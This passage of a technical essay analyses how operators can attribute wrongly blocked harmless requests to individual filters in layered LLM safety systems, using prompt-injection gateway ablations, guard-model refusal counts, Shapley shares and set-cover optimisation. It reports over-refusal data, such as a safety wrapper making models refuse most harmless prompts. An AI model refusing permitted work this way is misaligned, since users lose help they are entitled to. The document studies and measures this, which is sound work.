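BARBICAN also allows a direct test of whether the effects of removing components separately predict the effect of removing them together. One run removed the similarity memory, and another removed the calibration stage, which sets the thresholds for sending prompts to arbitration. A combined run removed both and fixed the arbitration verdict to "malicious".

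| Change | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked | Saved | Attacks blocked | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | – | 10,084 | – |
| Arbitration fixed to "malicious" | 520 | 0 | 10,096 | −12 |
| Memory removed | 314 | 206 | 9,826 | 258 |
| Calibration removed | 461 | 59 | 9,269 | 815 |
| All three changes | 255 | 265 | 8,903 | 1,181 |

Made separately, the changes avoid 206, 59 and 0 wrong blocks on harmless prompts, which add up exactly to the 265 avoided when the changes are combined. The additional attacks let through by each change add up to 1,061, but the combined changes let through 1,181. More than 100 attacks therefore got through only when the changes were combined, presumably because either the memory or the calibrated thresholds could block them without the other. Two stages can overlap on attacks without overlapping on harmless prompts, so an ablation that measures only detection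 is a poor guide to how changing several stages together will affect wrong blocks.

These are net counts, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The published table also gives the number of decisions that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. For the two single removals, these numbers equal the net changes, so the runs released exactly 206 and 59 harmless prompts and blocked no new ones. For the combined run, they exceed the net changes by 12, so the gateway blocked 12 prompts it had previously allowed. These are probably the same 12 attacks that the fixed verdict blocks by itself. But if all 12 were harmless, the combined run would have released 277 harmless prompts and newly blocked 12.

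Even with an exact sum, the 206 and the 59 could include some of the same prompts, because prompts that only the combined run released could offset the overlap. Comparing the published records prompt by prompt would settle this. The result may not hold for other traffic. The project's generator wrote 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts, and the full gateway's false-positive rate was 18.0% on 1,103 harmless records from independent collections.

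### Filters that depend on earlier requests

A filter's verdict can also depend on earlier requests. The same research group's audit of an earlier gateway, *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, compared 1,120 groups of identical texts. In 13 of them the gateway treated the copies differently, and each time the exception was among the first 48 requests of the run. The component that supplied the thresholds had a warm-up period of about 50 requests. One harmless text got through during the warm-up, but the gateway referred a later copy to a human reviewer. An operator who collects logs just after a restart could therefore make the wrong forecast for normal operation.

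An operator has to decide what counts as a block before comparing configurations. In the audit, adding a language model as a reviewer left the number of flagged harmless inputs at 178 but turned 49 referrals to a human into outright blocks. The reviewer therefore added no blocks if referrals count as blocks, and 49 if they don't.

### Filter blocks and the model's own refusals

The language model itself is the last filter in the chain. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates the model's refusals from the blocks of a guard model in front of it. When the guard blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed message and the system never queries the language model, so no prompt can count as both a guard block and a model refusal. Evaluators can find the guard's blocks by searching stored responses for the exact message, then use a second model to judge which of the remaining responses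 are refusals.

In one test with 100 harmful prompts, the guard WildGuard blocked 30 and the language model refused 44 of the rest. The guard produced 30 of the 74 refusals, or 41%. Customers of Anthropic's API can't always tell the two kinds of refusal apart, because both have the same stop reason.

The split is exact, but it has the same weakness as first-to-fire credit because the guard always goes first. In another test, WildGuard screened 100 harmful prompts for each of two language models and blocked them all, so its share was 100% both times. Without the guard, one model gave harmful answers to 5 of the prompts and the other to 45. The guard therefore prevented nine times as many harmful answers with the second model, which can't be seen from the blocks alone.

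The number of harmless prompts a guard blocks also doesn't show how many would be answered without it. In this report's own counts, WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, GuardReasoner-VL blocked 14 and Llama Guard 3 blocked 1. On 100 harmless prompts selected to look risky, the counts were 78, 76 and 10. Removing WildGuard might lead to answers for anywhere from 0 to 13 of the ordinary prompts it blocked, depending on how many the language model would have refused anyway. The evaluator can only find that number by running the model on the blocked prompts.

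Some defences change how the model behaves instead of blocking anything themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested one called SAGE, a set of safety instructions placed around the user's message, on 100 harmless prompts, with and without an unrelated image attached. The models they used are older than those in current use.

| Model | Refused, text only | With wrapper | Refused, image attached | With wrapper |
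|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 59% | 20% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 71% | 79% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 47% | 21% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 91% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 14% | 63% | 23% |

A log of blocks would list all of these refusals under the model and none under the wrapper. Yet removing the wrapper from GPT-4o mini lowers refusals of text prompts by 55 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the wrapper raises refusals by 11 points on text alone but lowers them by 40 when an image is attached. Replaying logs can't predict these effects, because the wrapper had already influenced the model's recorded refusals.

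### Logs that stop at the first block

Even when filters are independent, the logs are incomplete if the system stops at the first block. OWASP CRS's *Self-Contained Mode* lists this as a disadvantage of the firewall's old default, in which processing ends at the first matching rule and the log records only that rule.

Such a log still contains some exact information. Suppose the three filters in the running example always run in the order A, B, C. The log credits A with 100 wrong blocks, B with 60 and C with none. A sees every request, so 100 is its true own count. C sees only what the other two passed, so its credit of zero is its true unique cost. Everything else has to be bounded:

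| Filter | Credit in the log | Possible own count | Possible unique cost | Possible Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (biology) | 100 | 100 | 0 to 100 | 33 to 100 |
| B (cybersecurity) | 60 | 60 to 160 | 0 to 60 | 30 to 110 |
| C (keywords) | 0 | 0 to 160 | 0 | 0 to 80 |

The number of requests that only one particular filter blocks can't exceed that filter's first-to-fire credit, because each of those requests is credited to it. This limit is often too loose to guide repairs. Here, the log shows only that removing A would release between 0 and 100 requests, while the true number is 40.

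The operator can learn more by changing the order of the filters. A third of the traffic could go through them in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A and a third in the order C, A, B. Each filter then runs first in one third of the traffic, which gives an estimate of how many inputs it fires on, and last in another, which gives an estimate of how many inputs only it fires on. If the system instead draws a random order for every request, each filter's expected first-to-fire credit equals its Shapley share. Neither method recovers the full table of firing patterns, and both need more traffic for the same precision.

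The better remedy is silent evaluation, in which every filter finishes its check and records its result, but only the usual blocking rule affects the user. Firewall operators already do something similar. Microsoft advises customers who want a stricter firewall to run the additional rules in log mode, study the logs and adjust the rules before enabling them. The netnea tutorial *Including OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* sets the blocking threshold to 10,000 points on a new service, so that the rules score every request but almost never block one. Because that setting also lets attacks through, a service already in use should keep its normal threshold and finish the remaining checks on a copy of each blocked request.

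The log needs to record each verdict separately. In version 3 of the CRS, the log entry for a block gives a total score but doesn't show which strictness levels contributed to it (OWASP CRS, 2026). The total is enough to explain the block, but not to identify which rule to repair.

Silent evaluation is easy for filters that read the user's request. It is harder for output filters, because the model has to answer the blocked request before the filter can judge the answer, and the operator may not want the model to answer dangerous requests at all. Running the evaluation on requests that people have already labelled harmless avoids most of this problem.

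### Rules that share one prompt

GOV.UK Chat's combined check puts all its rules into one prompt for a language model. The team launched it without accounting for the rules' order and relative importance, which *Output guardrails* lists as matters to investigate. Even if such a check returned a separate verdict on each rule, an operator couldn't simulate deleting a rule by ignoring its verdict, because deleting it would also change the prompt the model uses to check the other rules.

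Sometimes the dependence is deliberate. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find all the rules that a conversation violates, using 1,000 conversations and 3,000 written policies. Some policies contain exceptions, which waive another rule, and conditional rules, which make another rule stricter under certain conditions. A policy might forbid advice on drug doses except for hospital staff. Deleting that exception would block more requests from nurses, so its unique contribution to over-blocking is negative by design.

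How a model applies a rule may also depend on other, logically unrelated rules. *SafePyramid* compares two ways of applying a policy, in which the model either reads all the rules at once or judges one rule at a time. The score is the share of cases in which the model finds the right set of violated rules, averaged over four standards from a close match to an exact one. With policies of about 16 independent rules, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B scored 56.8% when it read the rules together and 65.3% when it judged them one at a time. GPT-5.5 scored higher when it read them together (70.7%) than one at a time (64.5%). With exceptions and conditions added, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B scored 12.1% on whole policies and 64.7% on single rules.

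The last comparison overstates the effect of the neighbouring rules, because in the one-at-a-time test the researchers had already picked out the relevant parts of the policy for the model. The independent rules are better evidence, since none of them refers to another. Still, *SafePyramid* doesn't delete single rules and measure the effect on the others, and its scores combine missed violations with false alarms. An operator has to run the deletion experiment on harmless requests. It would be sensible to include a version that replaces the deleted rule with one of similar length that never applies. This is the equivalent of substitution, and it separates the effect of the rule's content from the effect of a shorter prompt.

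### Users who try again

Blocks also change what users send next. Someone whose harmless question is blocked may explain its purpose and ask again, which *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulates with a language model as the user. Each attempt adds a request to the log, and a different filter may block the new wording.

In the running example, 40 requests set off only the biology classifier (A) and 20 set off only the cybersecurity classifier (B). Suppose 10 of those 20 came from people rephrasing a question that A had just blocked. Based on the log, removing A would prevent 40 wrong blocks. It would actually prevent 50, because those 10 rephrased requests would not be sent. B's own count would fall from 110 to 100 even though B had not changed. Treating a question and its rephrasings as one request avoids counting the same problem several times.

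There is little direct evidence on how often people try again after a safety block. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in one collection of real conversations and under 1% in another. Users tended to give feedback on poor answers more than on refusals, so an operator can't rely on complaints to detect repeated attempts.

How a refusal affects a user also depends on the other refusals they see. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of 18 AI responses. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. This result may not apply fully to safety blocks, because the explanations cited insufficient or conflicting information. If it does, repairing one noisy filter could make users more tolerant of the remaining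 blocks, and counting blocks would not reveal that change.

### A test for whether the logs are enough

An operator can check the assumption directly by using the logs to make a prediction and then running the system:

1. Run the full system twice on the same labelled harmless requests, from the same starting state, and note which outcomes differ. This measures ordinary variation. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş repeated BARBICAN's full run on a second machine, two of the 25,000 decisions changed.
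2. Use the log to list the requests that should get through without a given filter. For the biology classifier, these are the 40 on which it alone fires.
3. Switch the filter off, run the same requests again and compare the results with the list.

The operator has to compare individual requests, because the total can match the prediction even when the assumption is wrong. This would happen if 35 of the 40 requests predicted from the log to get through did so, along with 5 that were predicted to stay blocked. If mismatches are no more common than between the two full runs, the log is good enough for that filter on that kind of traffic. The operator should repeat the test for each filter and for any group that might be switched off together.

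The operator needs live runs from the start if one filter routes inputs to another, edits the prompt, shares a prompt with other rules or adjusts to past requests. In those cases, the operator also has to state what "off" means and add a run with the filter's verdict fixed to "harmless". If the filters work independently, silent evaluation is enough, with an occasional live run as a check.

A fixed set of requests can't show how users react. To measure that, the operator has to assign users at random to the old or the new system and keep each user on the same system for the whole trial. Assigning single requests at random would mix the two systems within one conversation, and a user whose question was blocked by the old system could rephrase it and get a response from the new one.

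## Should the shares add up to the total cost?

Even with logs that pass a live check, an operator has to decide which figure to report for each filter. In the running example, the Shapley shares add up to all 160 wrong blocks, while the unique costs add up to only 60. The figures have to add up to the total if people are using them to divide a bill. To decide what to change, people need to know the effect of that change, and such effects don't have to add up to the total.

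Suppose a company allows its service 160 wrong blocks per 10,000 harmless requests, the service makes exactly that many, and the company divides the allowance among its filter teams. If it counts every harmless request a filter flags against that filter's team, the teams' counts add up to 290, far over the allowance, even though the service is within its limit. If it counts only the requests that no other filter flags, 100 of the wrong blocks are assigned to no team.

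Platforms that publicly report removals by policy area make the same choice. YouTube assigns one reason to each video and counts removals without a recorded reason as "Other", so its figures can add up to the total. In TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, the figures for the policy areas can add up to more than the number of videos removed.

A fixed attribution rule can also make the shares add up to the total. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) describes a security gate for AI agents and divides its 1,473 refusals into 798 for actions that the host system had never permitted and 675 under the gate's own rules. When several of those rules deny the same action, the researchers attribute the refusal to one type of rule, called Valid, only if no other rule denies the action. Otherwise they attribute it to the first of the other rules in a fixed order. The count for Valid therefore also forecasts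 how many refusals dropping Valid would lift. The counts for the other rules depend on the chosen order, as with first-to-fire credit.

### Removing a group of filters

An operator can't work out the effect of switching off both the cybersecurity classifier (B) and the keyword list (C) from either list of figures.

| Filters removed | Requests released | Sum of unique costs | Sum of Shapley shares |
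|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 65 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| A and B | 80 | 60 | 125 |
| A and C | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| B and C | 60 | 20 | 95 |
| A, B and C | 160 | 60 | 160 |

The unique costs are right for every single filter and wrong for every group. The Shapley shares are right only when everything goes.

In an any-filter system, removing a group of filters releases the requests on which no filter outside the group fires. The sum of the group's unique costs is at most this number, because it leaves out requests that set off several members of the group. The sum of the group's Shapley shares is at least this number, because it includes all the released requests, plus part of the requests that set off both a member and an outside filter. For B and C, the number is between 20 and 95.

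No list of single-filter figures can reliably show how many harmless requests removing several filters together would release. Suppose four filters, A, B, C and D, each fire on 40 harmless requests. In one service, A and B fire on the same 40 requests, and C and D fire on another 40. In a second service, A is paired with C, and B with D. In both services, every filter has an own count of 40, a unique cost of 0 and a Shapley share of 20. Yet removing A and B releases 40 requests in the first service and none in the second. Any other measure that treats the filters alike would give the same figures for both services, because the second is the first with B and C swapped.

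### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists have argued about the same problem for decades. Their attributable fraction is the proportion of cases of a disease that would not occur if nobody were exposed to a particular cause. The counterpart for a filter is its unique cost divided by the total cost.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives an invented example. Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate of head and neck cancer is 12 per 100,000 person-years. The rate is 3 among those who only drink and 4 among those who only smoke. If the people who do both had never smoked, 9 of every 12 cases (75%) would not have occurred. If they had never drunk alcohol, 8 of every 12 (67%) would not have occurred. The two fractions add up to 142%.

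In Rothman's model of component causes, which resembles the NESS test, a sufficient cause produces a disease only when all its components are present. A case that needed both smoking and drinking is therefore counted once under each, so the fractions of cases attributed to each cause can add up to more than 1. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of such fractions "has no upper limit".

The 3-and-2 pair in a points system works the same way. In an any-filter system, the fractions instead add up to less than 100%, with 25% for A, 12.5% for B and 0% for C. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, describe the medical version, in which a person acquires two complete sufficient causes of an illness, either of which alone would have made them ill. They warn that this redundancy can make a true cause appear not to be one, as happens with the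 keyword list.

When several factors contribute to an outcome, their shares can add up to more or less than 100%. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, writes that they must add up to more, which is too strong as a general rule. The sum rises when the outcome requires factors to act together, but it falls when either factor alone is enough. These two effects can cancel. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine two people exposed to the same two hazards, one who falls ill from either hazard and another who falls ill only from both together. Removing either hazard prevents one of the two cases, so each hazard's share is half and the shares add up to exactly 100%, although the hazards interact in both people. An operator therefore can't take a sum of 100% as proof that filters act separately.

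Some researchers estimate the joint effect by assuming the causes act independently. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* does this by multiplying the proportions of cases that would remain after each dietary improvement. For the three filters, the same formula gives 1 − 0.75 × 0.875 × 1, or about 34%, as the effect of removing all of them, but the true effect is 100%.

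### Average fractions and the objections to them

In 1995, Eide and Gefeller proposed fractions that do add up. A sequential attributable fraction is the further reduction in disease from removing one cause after certain others have been removed. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) reports their example of chronic cough. Smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%, so dust's share is 10.0% if it is removed second.

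The average attributable fraction is the mean of a cause's sequential fractions over every order of removal. *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals* (Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula with the same weights as the Shapley value. The two are identical because reversing an order of removal gives an order of switching on. For example, removing filters B, C and A in that order releases 20, 40 and 100 requests, and switching them on in the order A, C, B adds 100, 40 and 20 blocked requests.

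Average fractions add up to the combined effect of the causes studied, which needn't be 100%, and they do so even if the causal model is wrong. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) estimated a combined fraction of 88.6% for ten stroke risk factors, with physical inactivity accounting for 19.5 percentage points. When they left out the effects of inactivity on other risk factors, such as blood pressure, its share fell to 16.5 points, but the total stayed at 88.6%.

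Critics also object that dividing a jointly caused case has no factual basis. Rothman and Greenland's example is yellow shanks, a trait that appears only when fowl with the right genes eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains would call the trait genetic, while a farmer who owns only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn would call it dietary. Every case requires both causes, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to allocate a portion to each. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2007) cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who considered such partitions meaningless for understanding causes or predicting the effects of interventions.

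This is a good objection to presenting a Shapley share as a discovery about what a filter did. It is weaker against a company that adopts equal splitting as a budgeting convention, because the company can do so without claiming to know how much of the over-blocking each filter caused.

Krieger's more practical objection is that forcing the shares to add up to the total misleads the people who allocate money. The best estimates in Richard Doll and Richard Peto's 1981 table of the causes of cancer added up to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that the fractions could overlap and hoped that nobody would add them. A 1985 version gave the total as "200 or more". According to Krieger, scientists and journalists still read the figures as parts of 100%, so a warning in the text evidently isn't enough to stop readers from adding them up.

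The shares can also add up to 100% without splitting any case. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns weights to classes of sufficient causes, including combinations of exposures, rather than to single exposures. A firing-pattern table does the same for filters by listing 40 requests under "B and C" instead of 20 under each.

### Raising a threshold

Levine mainly objects that an attributable fraction means little until someone specifies the intervention. Persuading people to eat better and giving them liposuction would both reduce obesity but would affect mortality differently. Removing a filter is a precise intervention, but operators more often re-tune one, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier.

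Raising a filter's threshold unblocks a harmless request only if the request's score lies between the old and new thresholds and no other filter fires on it. It therefore unblocks at most the harmless requests that only this filter was blocking, and usually fewer.

Suppose the biology team raises A's threshold so that A stops firing on half the requests in each firing pattern. A's count falls from 100 to 50, but only 20 more requests get through, because other filters still block the remaining 30. A's Shapley share falls from 65 to 32.5, while B's rises from 60 to 67.5 and C's from 35 to 40. A bonus scheme based on these shares would credit the biology team with preventing 32.5 wrong blocks instead of 20, and would penalise the other two teams even though they had changed nothing.

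Real changes are seldom so even. Requests full of alarming words may score high on A and also set off other filters. In that case, a small rise in A's threshold would mostly affect requests on which A fires alone, so more requests would get through than if the change were even. The operator needs logged scores to check whether this is the case, and can also use them to see what would happen if two teams raised their thresholds together, which can release requests that neither team could release alone.

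### Harmful requests that only one filter catches

Operators have to weigh a filter's wrong blocks against the harmful inputs that would get through without it. A filter's own count of blocks can exaggerate the benefit of using it. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an input filter blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, but that count includes any that the language model would have refused anyway. On the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, the filter blocked 24, and refusals rose by the same number, from 3 to 27. On this test, the filter's own count was therefore a good estimate of the wrong refusals it added.

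As the BARBICAN runs showed, filters can also overlap differently on harmless and harmful inputs. Suppose the service in the running example also receives 200 harmful requests:

| Firing pattern | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 40 | 100 |
| B only | 20 | 5 |
| C only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 20 | 40 |
| A and C | 10 | 20 |
| B and C | 40 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 30 | 32 |
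| Total | 160 | 200 |

The company considers one missed harmful request as bad as five wrong blocks. By that standard, it shouldn't remove any single filter. Dropping C would release no harmless requests and miss one harmful request. Dropping B would release 20 harmless requests but miss 5 harmful ones, which are as bad as 25 wrong blocks. Dropping A would miss 100 harmful requests.

But dropping B and C together is worthwhile, because it releases 60 harmless requests and misses 8 harmful ones, which count as 40 wrong blocks. The two filters share 40 wrong blocks but only 2 catches, which an operator who tests one removal at a time never sees. The result is the same for any weight between 4 and 7.5 wrong blocks per missed harmful request.

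Shapley shares don't help here either. Splitting each harmful request equally among the filters that caught it credits B with about 37 requests and C with about 23. If catching one harmful request is worth five wrong blocks, those catches are worth about 183 and 113 wrong blocks, well above the 60 and 35 attributed to B and C. Both filters therefore seem worth keeping, although the company would be better off removing both.

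### Choosing the whole set at once

Computer scientists call this choice red-blue set cover. Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian (2023) define it in *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment*. Given a collection of sets of red and blue elements, the task is to choose sets that together contain every blue element and as few red ones as possible. Here the harmful requests are blue, the harmless requests are red, and each filter is the set of requests it fires on.

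| Filters running | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 |
| A | 8 | 100 |
| B | 121 | 110 |
| C | 145 | 80 |
| A and B | 1 | 160 |
| A and C | 5 | 140 |
| B and C | 100 | 120 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 160 |

If the policy is to catch all 200 harmful requests, all three filters have to run. The partial version of the problem only requires catching a minimum number. If the minimum is 195, the best choice is A and C, with 140 wrong blocks. If it is 190, the best choice is A alone, with 100. Another version allows both missed harmful requests and wrong blocks, and minimises their weighted total. If each missed harmful request counts as much as five wrong blocks, the weighted total is 100 + 5 × 8 = 140 for A alone and 160 for the full system.

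Large instances are hard to solve even approximately. For m sets, the algorithm of Chlamtáč and colleagues guarantees a solution within a factor of about m^(1/3) of the minimum number of red elements, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier guarantee was about m^(1/2). They also explain that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the minimum, even if each set contains only one blue element and two red ones. Under a stronger conjecture, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a factor slightly below m^(1/4).

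The problem is hard even when the rules are simple. Abidha and Ashok (2022), in *Red Blue Set Cover Problem on Axis-Parallel Hyperplanes and Other Objects*, prove that it stays NP-hard when the elements are points in a plane and each set contains all the points on one horizontal or vertical line. A comparable filter would block everything that has one particular value of a feature such as topic or country. They also show that such problems become manageable when certain parameters are small.

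The hardness does not matter for a handful of filters. With complete logs, a computer can check all million or so subsets of 20 filters. Adjustable thresholds make the search much larger. If each of the 20 filters can be off or at one of ten settings, the operator has 200 candidate sets and 11^20 configurations. For 200 sets, m^(1/3) is nearly 6, and a guarantee of at most six times the minimum number of wrong blocks is too weak to be much use. General optimisation software may still find the best configuration for a real log, but there is no proven guarantee that it will do so quickly.

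### Should this choice replace attribution?

The example supports the conclusion that operators should stop attributing wrong blocks to filters and choose the configuration directly. Operators attribute wrong blocks to decide what to change, and with complete logs they can compare the possible configurations instead. In the example, the company would keep two filters that it should drop if it relied on either unique costs or Shapley shares. An operator who has the full comparison gains nothing from the shares, whether or not they add up.

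This argument is right for a single operator with good data and an agreed weight for missed harm. But the choice in the example depends on 8 harmful requests out of 200, and attackers change their methods. B and C could look redundant in this month's data even if they are the only filters that would stop next month's attacks. Picking the best of many configurations on one sample also favours those that did well by luck, so the operator should test the winner on new requests before switching any filter off.

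The argument from accountability is that some people need to know who contributed to harm that has already happened. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, note the growing role of epidemiology in regulation and lawsuits, where a court may want to know how likely it is that an exposure caused a particular person's illness. *Unraveling Causality* distinguishes "why does it happen?" from "what if?", and the court's question is of the first kind. Knowing the best configuration for next month doesn't explain why the service blocked a nurse's question last month. Outsiders can also check a count of wrong blocks without knowing how many the company would accept to stop one harmful request, which they would need to know to judge its choice of configuration.

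However, holding a filter accountable doesn't always require shares that add up to the total. The keyword list's own count is enough to show that it took part in 80 wrong blocks. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers the Shapley value to simple counterfactuals when several agents share responsibility for an outcome. That preference makes most sense when there is something to divide, such as a prize or a budget. Otherwise, making the figures add up is a convention that provides no extra information.

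### What would settle the matter

The right figure to publish depends partly on how people use it. If the filters overlap enough for the choice to matter, the operator can test each measure against past filter changes by comparing how many harmless requests it would have predicted to get through with how many did. If most changes involved a single filter and unique costs predicted them well, unique costs are the figures to give engineers. If teams usually changed several filters together, engineers need group figures.

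An experiment would be better evidence. Engineers could receive the same log summarised as Shapley shares, unique costs or a firing-pattern table, and choose a fixed number of repairs. The best summary would be the one whose repairs release the most harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. An organisation that uses the shares for team budgets should also check whether a team can lower its charge without helping users, for example by merging two filters.

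For public reports, the choice should rest on evidence of how readers use the figures. If readers add them up despite warnings, as they did with Doll and Peto's table, the figures should sum to the total. An operator can publish four counts that do so without splitting any request between filters: 40 wrong blocks by A alone, 20 by B alone, none by C alone and 100 by more than one filter. The total is 160, and each of the first three counts is also the number of wrong blocks that removing only that filter would prevent. Regulators could ask for the fourth count in a standard form. According to the European Commission, large platforms published their first harmonised reports under the Digital Services Act in February 2026, using machine-readable templates.
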